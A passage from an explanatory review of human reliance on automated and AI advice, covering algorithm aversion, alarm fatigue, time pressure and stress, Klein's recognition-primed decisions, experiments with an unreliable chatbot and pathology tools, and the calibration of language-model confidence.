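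Aversion and appreciation are compatible because they appear in different conditions. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and most of them compared it with other people, not with themselves. People can also appreciate an algorithm in this sense and still rely on it too little. Suppose the best weight on an algorithm's advice is 0.8. A person who gives it 0.4, but would give the same advice from a stranger only 0.3, appreciates the algorithm but gives its advice half the best weight.

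Seeing a machine's errors does not always destroy trust in it. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, where feedback exposed every wrong recommendation, participants' trust fell by an average of only 0.027 points per case on a seven-point scale, or about half a point over the whole session. The decline appeared in only one of the two sets of cases. Unlike the participants in Dietvorst's experiments, these participants had no other forecaster to turn to, although they could reject any recommendation.

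### Alarms that are usually false

People who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and hospital staff call it alarm fatigue. Even an accurate alarm system, like the attack-warning system described earlier, produces mostly false alarms when real events are rare.

In laboratory experiments by James Bliss and colleagues in the 1990s, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, an approach psychologists call probability matching. This can be very expensive. Suppose 20 of 100 alarms are real, responding to an alarm costs $1, and ignoring a real one costs $50. Responding to all of them costs $100. Someone who responds to 20 at random can expect to catch only four of the real ones, at a total cost of $820. When nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, the best policy is to respond either to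 all of them or to none.

If only one of the 100 alarms is real, responding to all of them still results in a loss of 100, but ignoring them all results in a loss of only 50. A nurse who ignores such alarms is not giving them too little weight. The remedy is to change the alarms, because telling the nurse to be more vigilant would increase the loss.

False alarms can also affect what people do when the alarm is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that a system prone to false alarms made people less willing to respond to its alarms and less willing to rely on its silence. Missed events seemed to affect only how far people relied on the system's silence. False alarms may do more damage because people are more likely to notice them than missed events.

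The cry-wolf effect is not inevitable, however. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied American air traffic controllers and found no sign that they ignored collision alerts more often where more of the alerts were false. Controllers can look at the radar and see why an alert has sounded, whereas a pilot can't see that a chafed wire has set off a warning. If two aircraft did come close, the controller may regard the alert as reasonable even though no collision would have happened.

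### Both errors in the same people

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) measured over-reliance and under-reliance in the same 259 Swedish physicians and medical students. The participants classified 21 photographs of eardrums as normal or as showing one of two kinds of middle-ear disease. They then saw the photographs again in a different order, along with probabilities that the researchers had made up but presented as the output of an AI system. The probabilities favoured the correct diagnosis in 18 cases and a wrong one in three.

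When participants had been wrong and the AI was right, they stayed wrong in 746 of 1,530 cases (49%). When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). They therefore followed the AI in about half of these disagreements, whether or not it was right. This produced both kinds of error, but staying wrong was much more common than giving up a right answer because the AI was usually right.

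The first of these percentages may be too high. The counts imply that 70% of participants' final answers were correct, but Hedman and colleagues report 75% elsewhere. Depending on which counts are wrong, participants stayed wrong in a third to half of the cases in which the AI could have corrected them.

Hedman and colleagues measured automation bias by dividing the number of right answers that participants abandoned after bad advice by the number they kept. The ratio was 1.2 overall and 0.9 for physicians with at least 11 years' experience, who therefore gave up 47% of their right answers when the AI disagreed. Their accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice fell from 56% to 36%. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wrong advice did not mislead these physicians. When the AI gave good advice, the same group was less likely than others to keep a wrong answer.

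Whether the participants should have followed the AI more often depends on what they could have known. They would have scored 86% by always following it, but nobody told them how accurate it was. A physician who compared the AI's answers with their own first impressions would have found many disagreements, without knowing whether the AI or the physician was wrong.

### Knowledge of AI and willingness to follow it

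Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test how reliance varies with knowledge of AI. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Participants could then change their answer.

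Horowitz and Kahn scored participants' background in AI from their familiarity with it, their experience using it and a short quiz. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with middling scores, the highest rate, and 16% for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as algorithm aversion among people who know almost nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and more balanced reliance among those who know most.

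The curve is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The people with the most background in AI changed their answers least often, so a low switching rate cannot by itself show aversion in one group and balance in another. The rate also counts switches towards right and wrong answers alike. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among them, the rate of accurate use of the AI's advice rose with background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. The top scores should not be taken as a sign of expertise, though, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

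The word "bias" is also hard to justify for the middle group. In the practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, little better than guessing. Someone with that record who hears that an algorithm has undergone extensive testing has good reason to follow it whenever they disagree. Given what they knew, many participants may have followed the advice too little. But the researchers decided at random whether the advice would be correct, so it was probably right only about half the time, and judged by that accuracy, any reliance on it was too much.

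Participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from an extensively tested human analyst, but they preferred the algorithm to the analyst when testing was incomplete. Participants who had done well in practice were less willing to switch. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got every practice question wrong.

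### Whether people and machines do better together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published up to mid-2023 and found that, on average, a person and an AI system together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The pair still did better than people alone. Pairs tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when it was more accurate. They did worse on decisions than on creating content such as text and images.

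The experiments differ widely, and many gave people no information that the machine lacked, so the average does not show that combining people and machines is generally a mistake. Most of the experiments also predate today's language models. But stronger models are more often more accurate than the person, and adding a person tended to reduce accuracy in such cases. The Swedish physicians fit this pattern, scoring 75% with an AI that would have scored 86% alone.

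*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports the more hopeful result that AI support improved human experts and human support improved an AI agent. If both gains were in accuracy on the same cases, the best arrangement would be for the more accurate party to decide with the other's help. Most experiments give the person the final say in advance rather than testing who should have it.

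Agarwal and colleagues consider a different arrangement, in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and a radiologist usually decides without seeing its prediction when it is not. In their data, this led to fewer serious mistakes and took less time than giving every radiologist the AI's help. Perfectly combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own judgment would have been better still, so they recommend separating the two only as long as radiologists keep misusing the predictions.

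A human supervisor may do harm by overriding a machine that is more accurate alone. For a yes-or-no decision, overriding the machine reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. One supervisor overrides it 100 times and is right 30 times, while another overrides it 20 times and is right 15 times. In the last column of the table, each machine error left in place counts as 10 units of harm, and each correct output overturned counts as 1.

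| Arrangement | Machine errors left in place | Correct outputs overturned | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Supervisor who overrides 100 times | 20 | 70 | 90 | 270 |
| Supervisor who overrides 20 times | 35 | 5 | 40 | 355 |

The supervisor who overrides 100 times nearly doubles the number of errors but causes the least harm. This supervisor could be an officer who can veto strikes that a machine proposes, if a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed target. If failing to act were much worse than acting wrongly, as it might be for an automatic brake that prevents collisions, the same supervisor would do great harm. An organisation therefore can't decide whether to let its staff overrule a machine just by knowing that the machine is more accurate than they are. It also needs to know how often their overrides are right and how much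 harm each kind of mistake does.

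## What time pressure and stress change

A pilot who sees a fire warning during an approach may have only seconds to decide, several other tasks to do, and good reason to be frightened. Any of these could keep the pilot from reading the temperature gauge. Researchers often group these together as "pressure", but they have different effects, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Time pressure, workload and acute stress

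A person under time pressure has less time than they would otherwise take, so they can gather less evidence before choosing. A pilot who has ten seconds and needs four to read each instrument can read only two, however calm the pilot is. In experiments with gambles, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson (1988) found that people under moderate time pressure mostly worked faster and skipped some of the information. Under severe pressure they also switched to simpler rules for choosing, and doing what the machine says is a very simple rule.

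Time pressure can increase missed targets more than false alarms. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high time pressure. The miss rate rose by 9.4 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4.0 points. Participants were slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%).

Workload is the combined demand of everything a person is doing at once. It can be high even without a deadline, as when a controller is handling a dozen aircraft that are all on schedule. High workload divides attention, which is why the participants Parasuraman and colleagues tested missed the automation's failures when they also had to fly by hand, but not when monitoring was their only task.

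Acute stress is a short, intense reaction to an active emergency. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency medical workers and reviewed earlier research on how such stress affects them. Acute stress can sharpen attention in people who think they can cope with the situation, but it tends to impair memory and organisation in those who think they can't. In a simulated heart emergency run by LeBlanc and colleagues, paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but they communicated less well, remembered less about the case and received lower overall ratings.

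Stress may also narrow attention. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people use fewer cues as they become more aroused. This helps at first, because they drop irrelevant cues, but does harm once they drop cues they need. A flashing red light will probably keep the pilot's attention when a small gauge does not, which would make commission errors more likely.

The most prominent cue does not always come from the machine, though. A paramedic absorbed in a difficult procedure may not notice that the monitor shows the patient getting worse. Narrowed attention could therefore make people rely on a machine too much or too little, depending on how prominent its output is.

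People under stress also fall back on familiar patterns, as the paramedics did with their checklists. If every fire warning in a pilot's training was real, the pilot has practised only the response to a real fire, and stress will make that response more likely even when the warning is false.

### Klein's account of expert recognition

Experts often make good decisions by falling back on a familiar pattern. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about choices they had made under great time pressure. The commanders said they had seldom compared options, and had usually recognised the situation as a familiar type and known at once what to do.

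Klein called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, an expert who recognises a type of situation knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and what action usually works. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out that action and goes ahead if it seems likely to work. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the plan or consider the next action that comes to mind. This is a form of Simon's satisficing because the expert takes the first workable option, but experience makes the first option they think of likely to be good.

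Recognition also alerts experts when something is wrong. In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He ordered everyone out without being able to say why, and the floor collapsed soon after. The main fire was in the basement below.

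Cases like this one are memorable partly because the hunch was right. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long been more sceptical of intuition, wrote a joint paper in 2009 on when to trust it. They agreed that the situation must have regular features that predict what will happen, and that the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Fire commanders can meet both conditions, while people who forecast distant political events usually can't. They also agreed that a person's confidence in a hunch is a poor sign of whether the conditions hold.

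A doctor may meet these conditions for recognising a sick patient but not for recognising a wrong answer from an AI system. The system may be new, its errors may be rare, and the doctor may never learn about most of them. Expertise can still help if the patient plainly doesn't fit the machine's diagnosis, much as the living room didn't fit a kitchen fire. For that to happen, the doctor must form an impression of the patient before the machine's answer suggests one.

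### Three experiments with an unreliable chatbot

A person who relies on a machine more when time is short may be doing the right thing. Suppose a machine is right 75% of the time, and a person is right 80% of the time with enough time to think but only 65% in a hurry. If their errors are independent and the person knows nothing more about the case, the person should keep their own answer when they have time and take the machine's when they don't. Time pressure causes automation bias only if people's reliance on the machine increases by more than their loss of accuracy justifies.

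*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in all, including a small online replication of the first. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

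Participants with AI access could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people solved. For Study 2, the last two columns cover only participants who used the chatbot at least twice.

| Experiment | Without AI | AI gives correct answer | AI gives wrong answer |
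|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 2, unlimited time | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Study 1 compared 121 people who had no chatbot with 238 who did. Access raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong (Shaw and Nave put the loss at 15 in their summary). People consulted the chatbot on only about half the puzzles. If having it available made no difference unless people consulted it, then consulting it raised accuracy by about 46 points when it was right and lowered it by about 27 when it was wrong.

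When people consulted the chatbot, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, by 12 points out of 100, although it was wrong about half the time. Those who trusted AI more did worse when the chatbot was wrong, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test did better.

Even so, people with the chatbot did slightly better overall, averaging about 51% if its correct and wrong answers are weighted equally, compared with 46% for people without it. Nobody told them how unreliable it was, and someone who usually gets such puzzles wrong has good reason to ask a chatbot. Their reliance on it is harder to excuse because its answers were easy to check. Anyone told that the ball costs 10 cents can work out in a few seconds that the bat would then cost $1.10 by itself. But they faced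 no penalty for mistakes, so by the checking rule even a few seconds' work may not have been worth it.

In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly placed puzzle, which measured how well they did alone. The time limit clearly made people less accurate, but some of the loss came from people who ran out of time, because unanswered puzzles counted as wrong.

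People with a time limit consulted the chatbot on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for those without one, although the researchers had expected people in a hurry to rely on it more. Those with a time limit followed its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). They followed its correct answers less often (67% against 80%), perhaps because some ran out of time after asking. The difference between these two decreases was not statistically significant.

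When the chatbot was right, it offset much of the effect of having less time. Frequent users with 30 seconds solved 71% of the puzzles in those cases, compared with 33% for people who worked alone under the same limit. When the chatbot was wrong, frequent users solved 12%. These users had chosen to rely on the chatbot, so they may have differed from the other participants in ways that affected the 71% and 12% figures.

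Time pressure mainly reduced people's ability to solve the puzzle after rejecting the chatbot's wrong answer, so a pooled analysis of all three studies contradicts the Study 2 result less than it first seems to. The analysis found that time pressure increased surrender to wrong answers, roughly tripling the odds that people followed a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. But judging by the changes that Shaw and Nave report, the share who followed wrong answers rose only from about 76% to 80%. The share who rejected a wrong answer and found the right one fell from about 18% to 6%, while the share who rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong rose from about 6% to 14%.

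Study 3 had no time limit. In one group, 238 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Another 212 received neither money nor feedback. Together, money and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The rewarded group also did much better without the chatbot, so its wrong answers still lowered their scores considerably. They solved 64% of the puzzles alone and 46% when the chatbot was wrong, a drop of 19 points, compared with 12 points for the unrewarded group. Reward and feedback made people better at the puzzles and more willing to reject bad advice, but did not reduce how far bad advice lowered their scores compared with working alone.

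### Cognitive surrender and automation bias

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the problem. They use "automation bias" for particular errors, and "surrender" for a general tendency to stop deliberating and depend on the machine.

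Surrender and automation bias differ. Someone who copies ten correct answers without thinking has surrendered ten times and made no errors. Shaw and Nave accept that copying may be sensible when the machine is far better than the person. A pilot who studies the gauge carefully and then gives the warning too much weight shows automation bias without surrendering. The two overlap when a person accepts a wrong answer unchecked, which Jovchevski and colleagues called "weak" automation bias.

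The experiments may not have measured surrender, because they recorded people's answers and not how they reached them. Shaw and Nave classified anyone who consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer as having surrendered. But the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of themselves, and more than half of the answers people gave without AI were wrong. Some of those who "surrendered" may have worked on the puzzle and reached the same wrong answer before seeing the chatbot's. Asking people for an answer before showing them the chatbot's would have helped to distinguish them from people who simply adopted its answer.

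The paper is a preprint. Its puzzles differ from most emergency decisions because each has one correct answer that anyone can verify with simple arithmetic, and none involves conflicting instruments or missing information. They are a good test of whether people will do a quick check, but provide little evidence about what people do when checking is slow or inconclusive.

### Pathologists with a ten-second limit

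The pathology experiment discussed by Jovchevski and colleagues tested how time pressure affects people doing their own job. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had the 28 experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, once unaided and once with a real system's estimates, two weeks apart. In each round, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The system's estimates were very accurate on about half the images and far off on the rest.

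The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert who had been right alone became wrong after seeing a wrong estimate. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assisted estimates (about 7%) in each condition. But the average error in these cases was 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it, so time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe.

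That second finding is weak. Rosbach and colleagues did not test it statistically because there were so few cases, and errors within each group of 19 varied so widely that chance could easily explain the difference.

The count of 19 is also a crude measure of how often the machine misled people. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common kind of DNA test. If the true figure is 30%, an expert who moves from 26% to 24% counts as a case of automation bias, but one who moves from 60% to 90% does not. People could therefore rely on the machine considerably more without changing the count.

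The experts relied on the system slightly more with the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the system) to 1 (copying it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. The scale is flawed because it counts any change from the first estimate as a move towards the machine. An expert who goes from 40% to 30% after the system suggests 70% scores 0.2, despite moving away from the system's estimate. However, in a separate analysis that took direction into account, the experts also gave the system's estimates more weight under time pressure.

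This increase may have been justified. Without AI, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they had only ten seconds. If the system's errors were typically as large as the experts' unhurried errors and independent of them, the best weight on its estimate would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56, an increase of the same size as the one the researchers measured. With the system's help, the countdown raised the average error only from 11.7 to 12.2, but the experiment was too small to show that the AI had reduced the effect of time pressure.

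Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied a different bias in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Their experiment may be the same one, since it also had 28 pathology experts, 20 images and a two-week gap. Experts who were wrong at first followed the system more closely when its estimate resembled their own, which the researchers call confirmation bias. Time pressure raised reliance on the system overall but, contrary to the researchers' expectation, seemed to weaken this bias.

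A weaker confirmation bias may mean only that hurried experts were less selective about which estimates they followed. That would improve their decisions when the system was right and they were wrong, but harm them in the opposite case.

### Where the time is lost

Both pathology papers compare a countdown with no countdown, but the point in a decision at which people run short of time also matters. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to work out which medicine to give to imaginary sick aliens. Some people saw an AI recommendation with an explanation before deciding, and others saw it after making a first decision.

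In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, a time limit made participants over-rely more on advice they saw first than on other kinds of assistance, and answer faster with it. Participants without a limit did not show this pattern. A hurried person who sees advice first can skip the problem altogether, whereas someone who has already answered has done at least some of the work.

The first experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. People changed their behavior when the timer was introduced and did not change back when it was removed. If this is general, habits people adopt in a rush could persist when they again have time to check. Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis, only the people who over-relied less did better with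 the AI than either they or the AI could alone.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 participants two faces for two, five or ten seconds, then asked whether both belonged to the same person. Participants next saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system and could change their own. The system's advice helped most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds.

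The researchers had truthfully told participants that the system was right on 92.3% of trials. The system's wrong answers misled people at every time limit. But people with its help were still less accurate on average than the system alone, so most of them would have done better to follow it more. An earlier preregistered experiment by Hua and colleagues had shown the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant, perhaps because the faces were too easy to match.

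The wider evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. A person with very little time may be unable to read the machine's advice, and would then fall back on their own first impression.

### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) filled a corridor with artificial smoke, which comes closer to an emergency than a countdown on a computer screen that is unlikely to frighten anyone. Each participant first followed a robot to a meeting room, and the robot guided half of them badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it and made it enter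 the wrong room or go round in circles.

While the participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, smoke set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the robot, now lit up, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier.

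The researchers also ran smaller exploratory tests, bringing the total to 42 volunteers, most of them students. In some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

All of the approximately 13 people who had seen the robot fail still followed it, which suggests that at least 79% of similar people would do so in the same circumstances. The result is hard to generalize beyond those circumstances because everyone had come to take part in a study and had already followed this robot once at the researchers' request. Some may have assumed that following it again was part of the task, or that a university would not lead them into a real fire. In the main experiment, the robot also directed people to a real exit, so those who knew nothing about where the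 fire was had no strong reason to reject it.

The experiment also had no group that faced the same choice without smoke, so it cannot show that stress made people follow the robot. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants in earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under the time pressure of the emergency. But the simulations also differed in other ways, such as having no physical robot.

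People do not always follow robots out of buildings. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes another group's simulated evacuation, in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a robot. Those people were in a crowd and could follow each other, whereas Robinette's participants seem to have had no one else to follow. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper by Wagner and a colleague, calls the influence of three factors speculative: people's attitudes to automation, the reason for the emergency and the robot's human-like features.

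### What a laboratory time limit leaves out

In a real emergency, the stakes rise along with the time pressure. Under the checking rule, a shorter deadline weakens the case for checking, while a larger possible loss strengthens it. A laboratory countdown shortens the deadline without raising the stakes, so it may exaggerate how much people stop checking. But participants in these timed experiments were in no danger, so the results may understate the effects of narrowed attention and poor memory. Because these errors push in opposite directions, nobody can use the effect of a 30-second limit on a puzzle to predict how people would act in a cockpit fire.

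A countdown also differs from ordinary time pressure at work. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because each case has its own deadline. A pathologist with 60 slides to read in an hour can spend five seconds on an easy one and five minutes on a hard one. A ten-second limit on every slide prevents this, so it may produce more errors on hard cases than a busy clinic would. But a heavy caseload can last all day and tire pathologists in a way that a short experiment does not.

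People in an emergency seldom know exactly how long they have to decide. A pilot with a fire warning has to judge how long it is safe to keep investigating before acting, and may act in three seconds when ten were available. Experiments that set the deadline for people cannot detect this mistake, even though stress might well make it more common.

The finding that people do worse alone when they have less time is the most likely to carry over outside the laboratory, because it appeared with puzzles, tissue images and luggage, and has a simple cause. A good machine therefore helps people more when they are hurried. Hurried people may also follow a wrong machine more often, but this is much less certain, because even in the laboratory the effect varied with the task and with when the advice appeared.

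Wagner argues that laboratory results may not hold in a real evacuation, where people may be tense, confused and inattentive. He says researchers should support simulations with experiments using real robots in realistic settings. Such experiments are hard to run, and his group has turned to virtual reality to stage more threatening emergencies, although participants still know they can take the headset off.

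## Judging a machine's output with incomplete information

Even a calm pilot with plenty of time may be unable to judge a fire warning properly, because the cockpit may not provide the necessary information. The pilot needs to know how often the warning is wrong in similar conditions, what triggered it, and whether the other instruments would read differently if it were false. Suppose the manufacturer found that 90% of warnings meant a real fire, but hardly ever tested an engine with a leaking hot-air duct, which can heat the sensor when nothing is burning. Suppose also that the temperature gauge uses the same sensor. A pilot whose duct is leaking then sees a warning with a good record and a high temperature reading, but neither is much evidence of a fire.

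### Accuracy in unusual conditions

Developers often report a system's accuracy as an average over test cases, most of which may be ordinary. Suppose a system identifies vehicles in aerial photographs and is right 98% of the time in clear air but only 60% of the time in smoke. If 2% of the test photographs contain smoke, the average is 97%. That figure is correct for the test photographs, but during a large fire or a battle, 70% of the photographs might contain smoke, and the same system would then be right 71% of the time.

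The developer could report the accuracy in smoke separately, but a test of 1,000 photographs would include only about 20 with smoke. If the system got 12 of those right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in smoke would run from 36% to 81%, which is too wide to be much help. Testing it on a larger number of photographs with smoke would narrow the interval. But developers cannot test for conditions they have not foreseen, such as an enemy's new way of disguising its vehicles.

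People may also be unsure which past cases count as similar, which philosophers call the reference class problem. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher when a caller seemed to be describing a cardiac arrest. The software relied on a Danish language model and had some trouble with dialects, accents and callers who did not speak Danish.

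A dispatcher who hears a strong accent should put less trust in the software's average accuracy. A more relevant figure might be its accuracy for callers with any accent, with this accent, or with this accent on a bad line. Each narrower group resembles the present call more closely but contains fewer past calls, and the narrowest may contain none. The dispatcher knows the call is unusual but has to guess how much that affects the software's accuracy.

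### Stated confidence

A confidence score could fill this gap if it were lower in the cases that the machine was likely to get wrong. Scores are calibrated if outputs with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. But calibration alone is not enough. A system that is right 79% of the time could give every answer a score of 79%, and those scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

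*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models, none newer than mid-2025. On average, the models gave their answers 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, and overconfident on logic puzzles, where they were right 59% of the time.

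In another test, the models had to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and estimate the chance that the guess was close enough. When "close enough" meant within one year, they put the chance at 34% on average, but it was actually under 10%. Across all versions of this test, the five models marketed for reasoning had an average confidence of 53.5% and an average accuracy of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average accuracy of 52.8%. Newer models may be better calibrated than either group.

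People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, in which difficulty directly lowers accuracy but lowers confidence less reliably. If so, confidence scores are likely to be most inflated on hard and unfamiliar cases, where average accuracy is also a poor guide.

### What people do with confidence scores

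People can learn to correct for a machine's overconfidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people saw a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and learned the result each time. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help them.

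For one group, the system was so overconfident that an answer with a confidence score of about 75% was as likely to be wrong as right. This group judged 55% of the answers correctly in the first ten of 50 trials and 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions.

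Participants had immediate feedback and a pattern that never changed, but people in a crisis may have neither. With models like those Michael and colleagues tested, experience could even make a person's judgement worse. Someone who has used a model mostly for easy questions may learn that it is right more often than its scores suggest, and start adjusting the scores upwards. On a hard question, where the score is already too high, raising it adds to the error.

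Calibrating a machine's scores does not guarantee that people will use them better. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, gave people a neural network's forecasts of rain or of loan repayment. Calibration cut the average gap between the stated and actual frequency of rain from about 9 percentage points to less than 1. But it did not make people's decisions follow the forecasts more closely.

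Decisions did follow the forecasts more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed numbers for how people perceive probabilities. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. If people treat 90% as though it were 80%, the adjusted display shows 90% when the real figure is 80%. This correction is risky because it misleads anyone who takes the number literally or enters it into a formula. Following a forecast more closely also doesn't guarantee a better decision.

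*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of AI support in breast cancer care, found that low confidence scores reduced users' trust and agreement and made them take longer to reach a diagnosis. High scores raised trust slightly. The extra time is useful if low scores mark the cases that the machine gets wrong, but otherwise users spend it on the wrong patients.

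*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence that the AI displayed. This can improve the judgement of someone who was overconfident. But it is a problem for anyone who decides whether to override a machine by comparing its chance of being right with their own, because their estimate of their own chance now partly reflects the confidence that the machine displays.

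### Fluent answers

Chatbot users often see no confidence score and have to judge the chatbot's confidence from its text. When a language model chooses among possible answers, it assigns each a probability, which researchers can sometimes read but ordinary users usually cannot. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the beliefs of 301 people who read the models' explanations. The models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are now several generations old.

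The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

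Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them to tell right answers from wrong ones. People were also less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal probability, Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the responses in which it did. In those responses, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

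However, the participants' own answers did not improve. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge that the multiple-choice questions required, and participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Nizri and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which confidence scores helped people know when to trust a model but did not by themselves improve joint decisions.

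Knowing that a machine's answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can act on the doubt. A doctor can order another test or ask a colleague, options that participants in these experiments did not have. In an emergency there may be no time for either, so a warning that the answer is doubtful may not help the doctor find a better one.

### Explanations that persuade

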